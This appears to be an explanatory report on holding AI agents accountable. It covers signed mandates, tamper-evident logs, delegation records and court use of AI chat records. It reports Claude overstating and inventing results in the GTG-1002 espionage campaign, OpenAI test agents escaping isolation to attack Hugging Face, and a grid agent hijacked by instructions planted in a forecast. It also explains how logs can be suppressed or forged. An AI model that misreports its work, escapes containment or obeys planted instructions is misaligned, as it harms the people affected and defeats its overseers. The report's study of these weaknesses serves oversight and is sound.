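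Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require logging, but most of the other software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 does not, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs, as an attacker would have, and they would have worked just as well there. The harm was limited because Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not have Fina in their root stores, although Microsoft did. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it would probably not see an attacker who intercepted traffic before it reached the company's servers. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new type of certificate with public logging built in. A program that accepted only this type would reject unlogged certificates.

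### Who would watch a log of task specifications?

A law could require the town's engineers to log every specification for the grid controller before the AI system acts on it. The cryptography would need little change, because a Merkle tree can hold any kind of file, but monitoring would be much harder.

A fraudulent certificate must name the domain it impersonates to work, so the domain's owner can search for that exact name. Even so, Cloudflare missed twelve certificates. But a specification that harms a town need not mention the town. The malicious author could refer to the two lines and the local plant by equipment number. The negligent author's file is dangerous because it omits a limit, and no resident would know to search for that. Somebody who understands power grids would have to read the whole text.

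Most authors would also object to publishing their specifications. A grid operator's specification would reveal to attackers how much load each line can take, and a company's might give away its plans. The obvious compromise is to publish only the hashes. The public could then see when each entry arrived and, if the log required signatures, which key had signed it, but not whether the entry concerned concert tickets or a substation.

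After a blackout, such a log would still prevent the author from passing off a corrected version, with the line limit restored, as the original. But nobody could have told from the hash beforehand that the limit was missing.

Hashes can also reveal more than an author intends. If a company fills in a standard template and only the demand figure is secret, a competitor can hash the template with a thousand different figures and see which result matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this. But then nobody can prove what the hash stands for without that number, and a guilty author may claim to have lost it. An independent body would have to keep a sealed copy, or a legal duty to keep records, like the one European Union law imposes for some AI systems, would have to cover both the number and the text.

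A regulator, or an auditor sworn to secrecy, could read the sealed copies, but they would face a harder version of Cloudflare's problem with noise. If authors logged a million specifications a day and screening software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would get 1,000 false alarms a day. They could limit their attention to critical infrastructure, but they would probably have to rely on authors to label their own tasks. An attacker planning a blackout would label it as maintenance, although the false label might later help a prosecutor.

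Reviewers would have more influence if the law also required a waiting period between logging and execution. A two-day delay would matter little for a controller that will run for years, and a reviewer who spotted the missing limit could stop execution, so the log would help prevent harm. Emergency repairs could not wait that long.

Somebody also has to be able to punish the violations that reviewers find. Browser makers have that power because nearly everyone reaches websites through a handful of browsers, and a certificate authority that those browsers reject has almost no customers. The closest equivalents for task specifications are the companies that host AI models. They could refuse unlogged specifications and close the accounts of authors who abused the system, but they have no control over models that people run on their own hardware. A grid operator could cover those models too by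 setting its equipment to accept commands only from controllers with a logged specification.

Even then, the threat of expulsion would not deter an attacker who needs only one specification to black out the town. Symantec, by contrast, had customers to lose, and its certificates caused no known harm during the three years browser makers took to remove it.

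## Mandato: signed authority and a chained record for every tool call

An AI agent acts on the outside world by calling tools, which are software functions that do things like send an email or set a power line to 70 megawatts. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which developers decide which calls an agent may make. Developers usually write those limits into the application's code, where nobody signs them, and the application's log is an ordinary file that its operator can edit.

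*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes moving both the limits and the log into a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The proxy checks every call against a signed mandate, forwards or blocks it, and adds the decision to a hash chain. Unlike AP2's mandates, which cover only purchases, these can cover any tool, including power grid controls.

### The fields of a mandate

A mandate has eight fields:

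M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

The identifier, id, is unique to the mandate. P is the principal, the person or organisation that grants the authority, with a certificate or similar proof of identity. A is the agent, identified by its key, deployment and model version. Σ is the scope, a list of grants. Γ contains conditions on a call, such as the time of day or the session it comes from, and a declared purpose that the proxy copies into every log entry. V is the period of validity. D sets whether the agent may pass authority on to other agents, and through how many steps. The last field, σ, is the principal's signature over all the others.

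Each grant has four parts:

g = (τ, Π, κ, q)

Here τ names a tool, Π limits its parameters, and κ is the oversight class. Under *auto*, a call that fits the grant runs immediately. Under *confirm*, it waits for a person to approve it, and under *forbid*, the proxy blocks it but still logs the attempt. The optional quota q caps the number of calls in a period or their total amount.

Racioppi deliberately keeps the language for parameter limits small. An author can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number within a range, an identifier with a given prefix, or the presence or absence of a parameter. The proxy can therefore output a one-line explanation of each check, and the decision doesn't involve a language model.

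Suppose the grid company from the earlier example puts an agent in charge of the town's supply. Its head of operations signs a mandate that runs from 7 to 13 December 2026, applies only to calls from the control room's servers and declares the purpose "supplying the town". The agent may delegate once. The tools take whole megawatts, and the mandate contains four grants:

| Tool | Parameter limits | Oversight class | Quota |
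|---|---|---|---|
| Set import on a line | Line A or B; 0 to 95 MW | auto | 120 calls an hour |
| Set import on a line | Line A or B; 96 to 100 MW | confirm | none |
| Set output of the local plant | 40 to 80 MW | auto | 60 calls an hour |
| Disconnect a line | Line A or B | confirm | 1 call a day |

### Three calls through the proxy

A grant is admissible for a call if the mandate's signature is valid, the call meets the conditions in Γ within the period V, the tool and every parameter match, and some of the quota remains. The proxy then applies this rule:

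- PERMIT if an admissible grant has the class *auto*;
- ESCALATE if an admissible grant has the class *confirm*;
- DENY otherwise.

At ten past two on Monday morning, the town needs only 110 megawatts and the agent is preparing line B for repair. It calls the import tool to set line A to 70 megawatts, with the local plant supplying the other 40. That setting is within the allowed range of 0 to 95, so the proxy permits the call.

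A minute later, the agent asks to disconnect line B. The only grant that fits has the class *confirm*, so the proxy holds the call and shows it to the engineer on duty, along with the clause that requires her approval. She checks that line A and the plant can supply the town without line B, then approves the call.

Imported power is cheaper than the plant's, so at 02:16 the agent tries to import all 110 megawatts on line A. No grant covers that value, so the proxy denies the call.

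The proxy also denies calls when the mandate is missing or expired, or when the proxy's list of withdrawn mandates is out of date. These denials protect the company when an author forgets to include a grant, but not if the author omits a limit, as the negligent author did.

Overlapping grants can also undermine an author's restrictions. Under Racioppi's rule, an *auto* grant overrides any other grant that fits the same call. If an author forbids imports above 95 megawatts but leaves in an older *auto* grant that runs to 150, imports up to 150 megawatts are still allowed.

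### The log and its timestamps

Each decision leaves an entry with six parts: the time, the call, a reference to the exact mandate, the decision, the result of each check and a hash that links the entry to the one before. The proxy can also store a hash in place of a sensitive value, so that the company can disclose the value later without keeping personal data in the log. The calls above would leave these entries:

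| Entry | Time | Call | Decision | Checks | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 02:10 | Line A, import 70 MW | Permit | Line listed; 70 is within 0 to 95; 3 of 120 calls used | H(h₅₀₀ ‖ entry 501) |
| 502 | 02:11 | Disconnect line B | Escalate | Line listed; approval required; 0 of 1 call used | H(h₅₀₁ ‖ entry 502) |
| 504 | 02:16 | Line A, import 110 MW | Deny | 110 is outside 0 to 95 and 96 to 100 | H(h₅₀₃ ‖ entry 504) |

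Entry 503 holds the engineer's approval. All four entries also refer to the mandate that the head of operations signed.

Entry 504 is useful even though nothing happened to the line. If the log contained forty such denials and the company had kept the agent running, a claimant could use them to argue that its managers knew of the danger. A record of only completed actions would omit the denials.

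The company might therefore want to remove entry 504. Anyone who controls the whole log can delete an entry and recompute the later hashes, and the chain will look intact. To prevent this, the proxy periodically (say, every hour) computes a Merkle root over the latest entries and sends it to an outside timestamping authority, which signs the root together with the time. If somebody deletes entry 504 on Tuesday, the log no longer produces the root that the authority signed at 03:00 on Monday, and the authority will not backdate a new timestamp to Monday. An auditor can check this without trusting the company. Racioppi hopes that such a log would satisfy Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which requires automatic records for high-risk systems.

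The company can still suppress the entry during the 44 minutes between 02:16 and 03:00, because no outsider has a hash that covers it yet. Racioppi acknowledges that operators can do this. Timestamps every ten minutes would shorten the interval to ten minutes at most, but would require 144 timestamps a day instead of 24.

A timestamp also doesn't prevent split views, because it proves that a root existed at a certain time but not that it was the only one. The company could have two versions of the log stamped at 03:00, one with entry 504 and one without, and decide later which to produce. Racioppi mentions co-signing as a remedy for suppression. Witnesses like those proposed for certificate logs could refuse to sign the second version, although they could not recover an entry they never received.

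The log is complete only if every call goes through the proxy. In Racioppi's design, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot bypass it. A technician who operated a substation's switches from a laptop without going through the proxy would leave no entry in the log.

### Passing on part of the authority

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Under Mandato, an agent that does so issues a child mandate, which is valid only if it is no wider than its parent:

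Σ′ ⊆ Σ, Γ′ ⊇ Γ, V′ ⊆ V

The child may allow only calls that the parent allows. It must keep all of the parent's conditions, though it can add more. Its period must fall within the parent's, and it cannot weaken oversight by changing *confirm* to *auto*.

The grid agent could, for example, let a second agent set the plant's output between 40 and 60 megawatts on Monday morning. A child mandate that allowed up to 90 megawatts would be invalid, as would one that let the second agent disconnect lines without approval. The proxy checks every signature and every narrowing step in the chain. *DelegateGuard* (2026) applies a similar rule to the places an agent may send data. In its example, an agent that may send a contract summary only to the user and to internal systems cannot authorise a helper to send it to an outside address.

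A chain of steps cannot widen authority if no single step can. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proves this by induction in one line. *SentinelAgent* (2026) reports a more thorough test of a similar design. A program explored all 2,744,789 reachable states of the largest model and found no violation. Racioppi leaves a machine-checked proof to future work. Such proofs apply only to the design, so a programming error in the proxy could still let a wider mandate through.

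Narrowing authority at each delegation is not enough to enforce a quota. Suppose the grid agent, which may change imports 120 times an hour, gives two helpers a quota of 120 each. Neither helper has a larger quota than the grid agent, but together they can make 240 changes an hour. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation among his open design questions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that infrastructure outside the agents' control track budgets along the whole chain, including one for irreversible effects and one for the total damage the agents could do.

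Authority is also hard to withdraw once agents have passed it on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that some credentials let an agent issue narrower copies without contacting anyone, so there may be no quick way to cancel them all. It suggests limiting each credential to a fixed number of uses. Mandato avoids much of the problem within one company, because the proxy checks for withdrawals itself, but its current design does not cover agents that work under mandates from several organisations.

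### Recording the request

Mandato's log would show who authorised the call at 02:16, but not why the agent made it. The mandate contains limits and a short statement of purpose, while the actual request may be in a conversation that never passes through the proxy. Requests also change as agents pass them on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coordinating agent may summarise the user's task and give a helper only part of it.

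The Human Delegation Provenance protocol records these changes. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), published in March, describes a version in which a signed file called a token travels with the task. The token identifies the person who made the request and contains the request in plain language and the tools and data that the person declared the agents could use. An issuer, the system or person that creates the token on the requester's behalf, signs this first part. Each agent that handles the task then adds a hop, a record that contains a sequence number, the agent's name, the time, the hop that led to it and a summary of what the agent is doing.

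Let s₀ be the signature on the first part. The signature on the nth hop is

sₙ = Sign(s₀, hop₁, s₁, …, hopₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, hopₙ)

Changing one hop invalidates its signature and all the later ones, as in a hash chain. An auditor can check the whole record with only the issuer's public key, even offline and years later.

Suppose the head of operations asks for "the cheapest supply, with no more than 100 megawatts on either line". The first agent's summary is "plan the cheapest supply within the line limits", and the second agent's is "plan the cheapest supply". The auditor can see that the author asked for the limit and that it disappeared between the two summaries, which helps to determine who was at fault.

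The March version told agents to check the token before acting and to reject it if it had expired or belonged to another session. The current draft, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), published on 6 October, removes those checks. It forbids services from granting or refusing any request because of a token, and treats a missing token as something for an auditor to note. Dalugoda reasons that a second system of access control would give attackers another target. The protocol now provides only accountability and does not stop an agent that ignores the line limit.

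The record has weaknesses even for that purpose. The issuer signs every hop with one key, so a hop naming an agent does not prove that the agent knew about it. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs its own hop. Dalugoda plans to offer agent signatures as an option. An agent that writes its own summary can also misdescribe what it did. The draft recommends that a component outside the agent's control write the hop where possible, and Mandato's proxy would be well suited to this.

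Each signature covers only what came before it, so someone can also easily remove hops from the end of the chain, and the shorter record will still pass every check. In the example, the first agent could delete the second agent's hop, which would also remove the evidence that the second agent had dropped the limit.

### False parents and stolen keys

Delegation between companies also creates the risk that a forged record will blame the wrong company. Suppose the grid company uses a contractor's agent to schedule repairs. An attacker steals the contractor's signing key, disconnects both lines and publishes a false record that the grid company's agent gave the order. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) compare three ways of recording delegation and ask which would reveal the forgery.

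In a signed linked list, the child's record contains a hash of its parent's record, and the child signs its own record. The attacker needs only a copy of any record from the grid company. They hash it, put the hash in the forged record and sign with the stolen key. The hash matches and the signature is valid, so a verifier accepts the grid company as the parent.

The Merkle chain replaces the parent's hash with a Merkle root over all the records so far, but the attacker can compute the new root as easily as the contractor could. The forgery succeeds again because the grid company never has to sign anything that refers to the child.

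The co-signed graph requires both companies to sign each delegation between them. They sign the same statement, which contains the hash of the parent's record and every field of the child's record, including the child's identity, expiry time and a hash of its output. The attacker can supply the contractor's signature but not the grid company's, and can't reuse one of its old signatures because that would cover a different statement.

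Liu and Yu prove this formally. An attacker with the child's key always succeeds against the linked list and the Merkle chain. To succeed against the co-signed graph, the attacker would also have to forge the parent's signature, which has a negligible chance of working if the signature scheme is sound. The proof assumes the parent's key is safe. If the attacker steals both keys, the graph accepts the false delegation. The graph also doesn't prevent a company from rewriting the end of a chain that involves only its own agents, because the company holds every key needed to sign the new version.

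The extra computation is small. For chains of depth five, checking the delegation records took an average of 24 microseconds with the linked list, 73 with the Merkle chain and 499 with the co-signed graph. Liu and Yu also ran 30 tasks in each of several configurations with a real language model. A task took an average of 813 milliseconds with the co-signed graph and 771 with no evidence. The linked list averaged 826, even though it does less work than the co-signed graph, so chance probably explains much of these differences.

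The more serious drawback is that the parent must be online to sign. If it rejects the request or doesn't respond in time, the delegation fails. That is acceptable for a routine repair, but if a storm has cut communications, the contractor's agent might be unable to take on urgent work.

### Harmful calls within a valid mandate

The mandate for the grid agent has a serious flaw. On Monday evening, line B is back in service and the town needs 240 megawatts. The agent sets line A to zero, then line B to zero, and leaves the plant at 40. The proxy permits both calls because zero is within the allowed range of 0 to 95. The town gets a sixth of the power it needs and blacks out, even though nobody has disconnected a line or exceeded a limit.

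The agent might do this because its user asked for it or because an attacker planted instructions in a weather forecast. Racioppi states the general limitation: "constraints bound *authority*, not *judgment*". A compromised agent can use everything in its mandate, so he recommends narrow grants and quotas.

Narrower grants offer limited protection here. The company could issue a separate daytime mandate with a minimum import of 80 megawatts per line. The agent could still reduce the supply to 80 + 80 + 40 = 200 megawatts, which is 40 megawatts less than demand, and some customers would lose power. The minimum would also stop the agent from unloading a damaged line without a new mandate. The company needs the two imports and the plant's output to add up to demand, but Mandato's parameter limits check only one value in one call at a time. The company could prevent this shortfall by building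 a single tool that takes all three values and rejects any plan that doesn't meet demand, but the protection would then come from the tool rather than the mandate.

Another option is to send every large change to a person. South proposes something like this for agents that control physical systems such as a city's water supply. The agents would work within a safe range and refer high-consequence decisions outside it to a human operator. Mandato denies whatever its author has not granted, so the author must work out in advance which unusual calls deserve a human decision. But an engineer who receives a hundred approval requests a night will start to approve them by reflex. Racioppi plans to measure how long people take to respond and how often they abandon requests.

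An auditor may also be able to recognise harmful behaviour afterwards. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026) report in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* that signed records and an AI-assisted auditor correctly attributed 98 per cent of test attacks to the agent responsible, including attacks that complied with the protocol. A court would still have to determine which person was responsible for the agent's actions.

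With Mandato, the court can identify the head of operations as the person who signed a range that began at zero. It is uncertain whether this makes him liable. Racioppi models the mandate on a contract in Italian civil law by which one person acts on behalf of another, so signing it would be a legal act. He acknowledges that scholars and courts have yet to test this reading. One difficulty is that a contract needs two parties, and an AI agent is not a legal person. If the court rejected the analogy, the signature would still be evidence of what the head of operations had approved, but the court would decide who pays under ordinary liability law.

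The technology is also untested. Racioppi describes a system under construction and reports targets instead of results. One target is for the proxy to add no more than 5 per cent of a tool's typical running time in 95 per cent of automatic decisions. He also plans to measure how many of the limits that real organisations need can be written in Mandato's language, although the grid company's most important limit apparently cannot be.

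Some of Mandato's protection is prevention. When the agent tried to put 110 megawatts on line A, the proxy stopped it without anybody having to identify or punish an author, and it would have done so without a log. The log matters more for calls that the proxy permits or an engineer approves, because it can show who allowed them.

Deterrence matters most when the principal is the attacker. The head of operations could sign a new mandate that lets the agent disconnect both lines without approval. His signature would be genuine, and the proxy would permit both calls. As a preventive measure, the company could require a second official to sign. Without that rule, the main obstacle is his knowledge that the log would identify him.

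## AI chat records as evidence in prosecutions and in an espionage case

How strongly that knowledge deters him depends on what investigators and courts can do with such records. Signed mandates are too new for courts to have tested them, but prosecutors already use ordinary AI chats as evidence, including against a man in Los Angeles. Police in Tokyo arrested another man for malware he had made with AI. Both men could easily be brought to court. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a third case, in which it believes the culprits work for the Chinese state. It had a detailed record of what their AI did, but nobody is known to have been charged.

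### The Palisades fire prosecution

Shortly after midnight on 1 January 2025, a small fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades, a district of Los Angeles. Firefighters thought they had put it out, but it smouldered among the roots. Strong winds revived it on 7 January, and it became the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 buildings. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, of deliberately starting the first fire, probably with a lighter.

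The ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), written by an agent of the federal bureau that investigates arson, gives a timeline of the night. A camera first recorded the fire at 12:12:01. Thirty seconds later, Rinderknecht tried to call 911, and location data put his phone within about 40 feet of where the fire began. His call did not connect until about 12:17. While he was on the line, he asked ChatGPT whether you are at fault if a fire starts because of your cigarettes, and ChatGPT answered that you are.

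He also recorded his phone's screen for three minutes, capturing the emergency calls and the question. The agent concluded that he wanted to create evidence of an innocent accident. But a frightened smoker might have typed the same words. Investigators ruled out a cigarette on other grounds, including the weather and how fast the fire grew, and the question looks like a false alibi only if they were right.

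Prosecutors used older chats to show the defendant's state of mind. In July 2024, he had asked ChatGPT for a picture of a burning forest, a crowd fleeing from it and rich people laughing behind a gate. Jurors heard that he cursed at the chatbot when it objected to the violence of such scenes, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026). Investigators read thousands of his conversations, some from records OpenAI supplied. He used ChatGPT several times a week as a kind of diary, as América TeVé reports in *Declaran juicio nulo tras punto muerto del jurado en caso de incendio*, and once asked it why he was so angry all the time. *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) reports that he later asked how to delete all his video messages from iCloud, soon after investigators served a search warrant.

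The first jury deadlocked in June 2026, with ten of the twelve jurors in favour of acquittal. One of them said there was too little evidence that the defendant had started the fire. She told reporters that even if he had, he should not have to answer for the whole disaster when other people had been negligent too, according to Insurance Journal's *LA Palisades Fire Jury Fails to Reach Verdict in Arson Trial* (2026). Firefighters had testified in a separate civil case that bad decisions led crews to leave the hillside too early. At the retrial, a prosecutor reminded jurors not to consider how well the fire department had done its job, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Palisades arson retrial ends with conviction of man* (2026).

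The second jury convicted Rinderknecht on both counts on 20 November 2026. A judge is due to sentence him on 17 March 2027, and each count carries five to twenty years in prison. Ding (2026) reports in *Federal jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire* that prosecutors spent less time on his resentment of the rich and concentrated on evidence that placed him where the fire began. The last juror to be persuaded thought the strongest evidence against Rinderknecht was his own testimony that he was on the hill and neither smelled a fire nor saw fireworks. The juror was satisfied that nobody else had been there.

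The two trials differed in too many ways to show how much the chats mattered. But the chats were clearly not enough for the first jury, and the defence fairly called Rinderknecht's angry messages "evidence of the man, not evidence of the act". Attribution took a great deal of work even though the suspect had called the emergency services himself and driven back to watch the firefighters. Prosecutors said they had collected more than 17,000 pieces of evidence, according to CBS News in *Jonathan Rinderknecht found guilty in Palisades Fire case*.

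### Malware made with generative AI in Tokyo

Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, had no job and wanted easy money. In March 2023, he gave instructions to several generative AI systems and combined the results into a program resembling ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. The Japan Times (2024) reports that he admitted this to the police and said he had thought he could do anything with AI.

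The most important records in the Japanese case were apparently the defendant's own. Investigators believed he had done the work on his home computer and smartphone, according to The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). The police may not have needed to trace the program to an unknown author. The Mainichi's *Man accused of using generative AI to create virus in Japan 1st* calls the May 2024 arrest warrant "fresh", which suggests that they had already arrested him over something else. Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that he had also impersonated other people to buy SIM cards.

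In October 2024, the Tokyo District Court sentenced a man convicted of abusing AI to generate ransomware to three years in prison. The sentence was suspended for four years, so he would normally avoid prison if he stayed out of trouble during that time. *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware* (Dissent, 2024) reports that prosecutors had asked for four years in prison.

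Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes mattered as evidence because of what it suggested about his thinking, though it played no part in starting the fire. Hayashi's instructions helped to produce the program that the court punished him for making. Japanese law treats making such a program as an offence in itself, so prosecutors did not have to wait for it to harm anyone. An AI agent may go further than helping to make a harmful program and carry out the harmful act itself.

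The difference between a question and an instruction would also matter after a blackout. An engineer, a novelist or an attacker might ask a chatbot what happens when a town loses both of its power lines. A message telling the grid agent to disconnect both lines at six o'clock is much stronger evidence, because it is part of the act. Questions can still matter when the author was careless. If the author who omitted the line limit had asked a chatbot a week earlier whether 120 megawatts would overheat a line, and it had answered yes, a prosecutor could argue that the omission was reckless, not merely negligent.

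### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, against roughly 30 targets. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

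People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. The operators had misrepresented who they were and what the work was for.

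A prosecutor would be more interested in those few minutes than in the hours of automated work. Hacking law can be difficult to apply to steps an agent chooses for itself, but here a person knew about the intrusion and approved it. People also decided which data to steal.

Claude kept detailed notes on the services it found, the passwords it collected and the methods it used, so that one operator could take over from another. However, it often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. A court would therefore need the target's own records, not just Claude's claim, to establish that it had entered a system.

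Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It has not published when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took, but the group had already broken into several targets by then.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group (Fortune, 2025), but it published no evidence for this and named no person, military unit or contractor. It may have good reasons for keeping the evidence secret, since publishing it could teach attackers what to hide next time. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, refers more cautiously to a "likely China nexus" actor. Even if Anthropic is right, a company's confidence in its own analysis is not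 proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a court cannot try a group whose members nobody has named.

No government appears to have announced an arrest, indictment or sanction over GTG-1002 in the year after the report. American action against other hackers with suspected links to China suggests what might be possible. In August 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains used for two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It said a company in Nanjing ran the platforms and had clients including China's civilian intelligence agency and its military. The hackers had been active since at least 2018, according to the affidavit described in The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. China's embassy said its government opposes cyberattacks and accused the United States of using the subject to smear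 China.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that the department also had to correct its own account. It had presented a list of government bodies as victims, but two days later it called them targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them. Even investigators who think they know who a hacker was can have difficulty establishing what the hacker did.

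The case of Integrity Technology Group, a cybersecurity company in Beijing, shows that a sanction may achieve little. In September 2024, the FBI dismantled a network of more than 200,000 infected devices that it linked to the company, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions in January 2025. Zhang (2026), in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used By China-Linked Hackers To Target Critical Infrastructure*, reports that investigators found one of the company's suspected hacking tools on a server in March 2026 and a working login page for another that September. People were apparently still using the company's tools. The United States seized seven more domains in October, at least 21 months after the authorities were first able to name the company, but announced no criminal charges.

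### What a provider's records can prove

A company that hosts an AI model usually has an account name, payment details, the times and network addresses of each session, and the text of the conversation. If the model acts through the company's own service, the records may also include its tool calls. Together, these records can be good evidence that a particular account sent a particular instruction at a particular time. Mandato's log is meant to let outsiders detect tampering, but a provider's records usually don't. A provider with no stake in the case has little reason to falsify them, but it might be tempted to if its own model had caused the harm.

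Records from a false account may not identify who wrote an instruction. If someone signs up with a stolen card, the records point to the card's owner, and investigators have to trace the network addresses or the money. If six engineers share a computer and login in the grid company's control room, the provider can identify the room but not the engineer, though shift schedules and door records might narrow it down. Identifying the author was hardly an issue in Rinderknecht's case, because he typed the question while speaking to the emergency services on the same phone.

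Records can also disappear before anyone knows they matter. Investigators in Los Angeles used data from T-Mobile and AT&T to check whether other phones had been near the clearing, but Verizon's data for that night was no longer available when they started. The defence argued at the retrial that, without the missing phone data, the government could not rule out another person on the hill. Chat records can be lost too, since OpenAI's usual policy is to remove a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. If an author used a chatbot to draft the grid specification in October and the blackout came in January, the provider's copy of a deleted draft would probably be gone. A copy might survive on the author's laptop, and evidence that the author had tried to erase it could itself be damaging.

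A model that runs on the author's own hardware leaves no records with a provider. The police must find the machine before they can search it, and the author can wipe it before they do. Somebody planning a serious attack has a strong reason to work this way if a good enough model is available. Provider records are therefore most useful against people who didn't expect an investigation.

### The cost to other users

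Longer retention would help investigators, but it would also preserve the private conversations of many people who are not suspected of anything. This has already happened in the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, where a federal magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to delete. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other claimants a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

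The users were not parties to the case. Removing their names gives them limited protection, because someone who describes a rare illness and a small employer may still be recognisable. According to the January order, as Rakoff (2026) quotes it in *Memorandum*, users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they "voluntarily disclosed" to the company and that the company keeps in the normal course of business.

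Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, relied on that reasoning in a criminal case in February 2026. Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was the target of an investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents seized from his home about 31 documents that recorded his conversations with Claude, and he claimed that attorney-client privilege protected them.

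Rakoff disagreed, because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He considered the third ground a closer call. Heppner said he had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers, but they had not told him to do so. If they had, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He also rejected the separate protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* notes that another court reached the opposite conclusion on the same day, in *Warner v Gilbarco*, so the law is unsettled.

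The ruling concerns privilege. The documents came from Heppner's home under a search warrant that he did not challenge, so Rakoff did not have to decide when the police may demand chats from a provider.

The ruling gives people who write task specifications a reason not to ask about safety problems. An engineer who suspects that a limit is missing ought to ask about it, and the answer might prevent a blackout. But she may not ask if she expects a prosecutor to read the question aloud later. A narrower retention rule could cover only instructions that lead an agent to act on the outside world. It would preserve the most useful evidence against a group like GTG-1002 without retaining ordinary conversations. However, it would lose the earlier questions that can show whether an author was reckless or negligent.

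### Certainty and severity of punishment

Better records raise the chance of punishment (p), while tougher laws raise the penalty (S). In the condition p × S > G, the two are interchangeable. A one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison gives an expected sentence of one year, and so does a one-in-two chance of two years. But criminologists have generally found that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity. Nagin (2013) concluded in his review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* that the evidence for certainty is much more consistent than the evidence for severity, and that the certainty of being caught matters most. One likely reason is that people who discount the future heavily care little about the tenth year of a sentence.

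Some of the best evidence comes from Buenos Aires. After a bomb destroyed a Jewish community centre there in 1994, the government posted police officers outside Jewish and Muslim institutions. It chose the locations for reasons unrelated to car theft, which made their effect on theft easier to isolate. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks but hardly changed a block or two away.

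Lee and McCrary studied the effect of severity among young offenders in Florida, who face much harsher punishment once they turn 18. They estimated that the odds of offending fell by only about 2 per cent at that age. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), however, estimated that California's "three strikes" law, under which repeat offenders faced 25 years to life, reduced felony arrests by 17 to 20 per cent among people who already had two strikes.

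This research supports better attribution, but within limits. A police officer on the pavement makes arrest more likely and also gets in the thief's way, so part of the fall in theft in Buenos Aires came from physical obstruction rather than the risk of arrest. A log that identifies somebody months later doesn't obstruct the crime. The offences studied were also common enough to count and committed mostly by people the local police could arrest, so the research is of little use for judging how a foreign intelligence officer weighs the risk of an indictment in another country.

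Suppose better records let investigators identify the right author in 90 per cent of cases instead of 50 per cent. If the courts can reach 90 per cent of identified authors, the chance of punishment rises from 45 to 81 per cent. If they can reach only 2 per cent, it rises from 1 to 1.8 per cent. Longer sentences would add little deterrence in the second case, and neither better records nor longer sentences would deter an attacker who is indifferent to punishment.

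Anthropic could act against GTG-1002 without knowing its members' names or having the power to arrest them. It used its records to find and close the group's accounts. This prevented further use of those accounts, but the operators could still open new ones or switch to another model.

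## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. Nobody had asked for the attack, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 chose which organisations Claude would attack. OpenAI had no malicious purpose. It is also famous, has a lot to lose and is well within the reach of American courts, so accountability should work here if it works anywhere.

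### From the attack to the published reports

Each agent in ExploitGym receives a program with a known weakness and instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof it has broken in. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on such tasks. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got round its controls.

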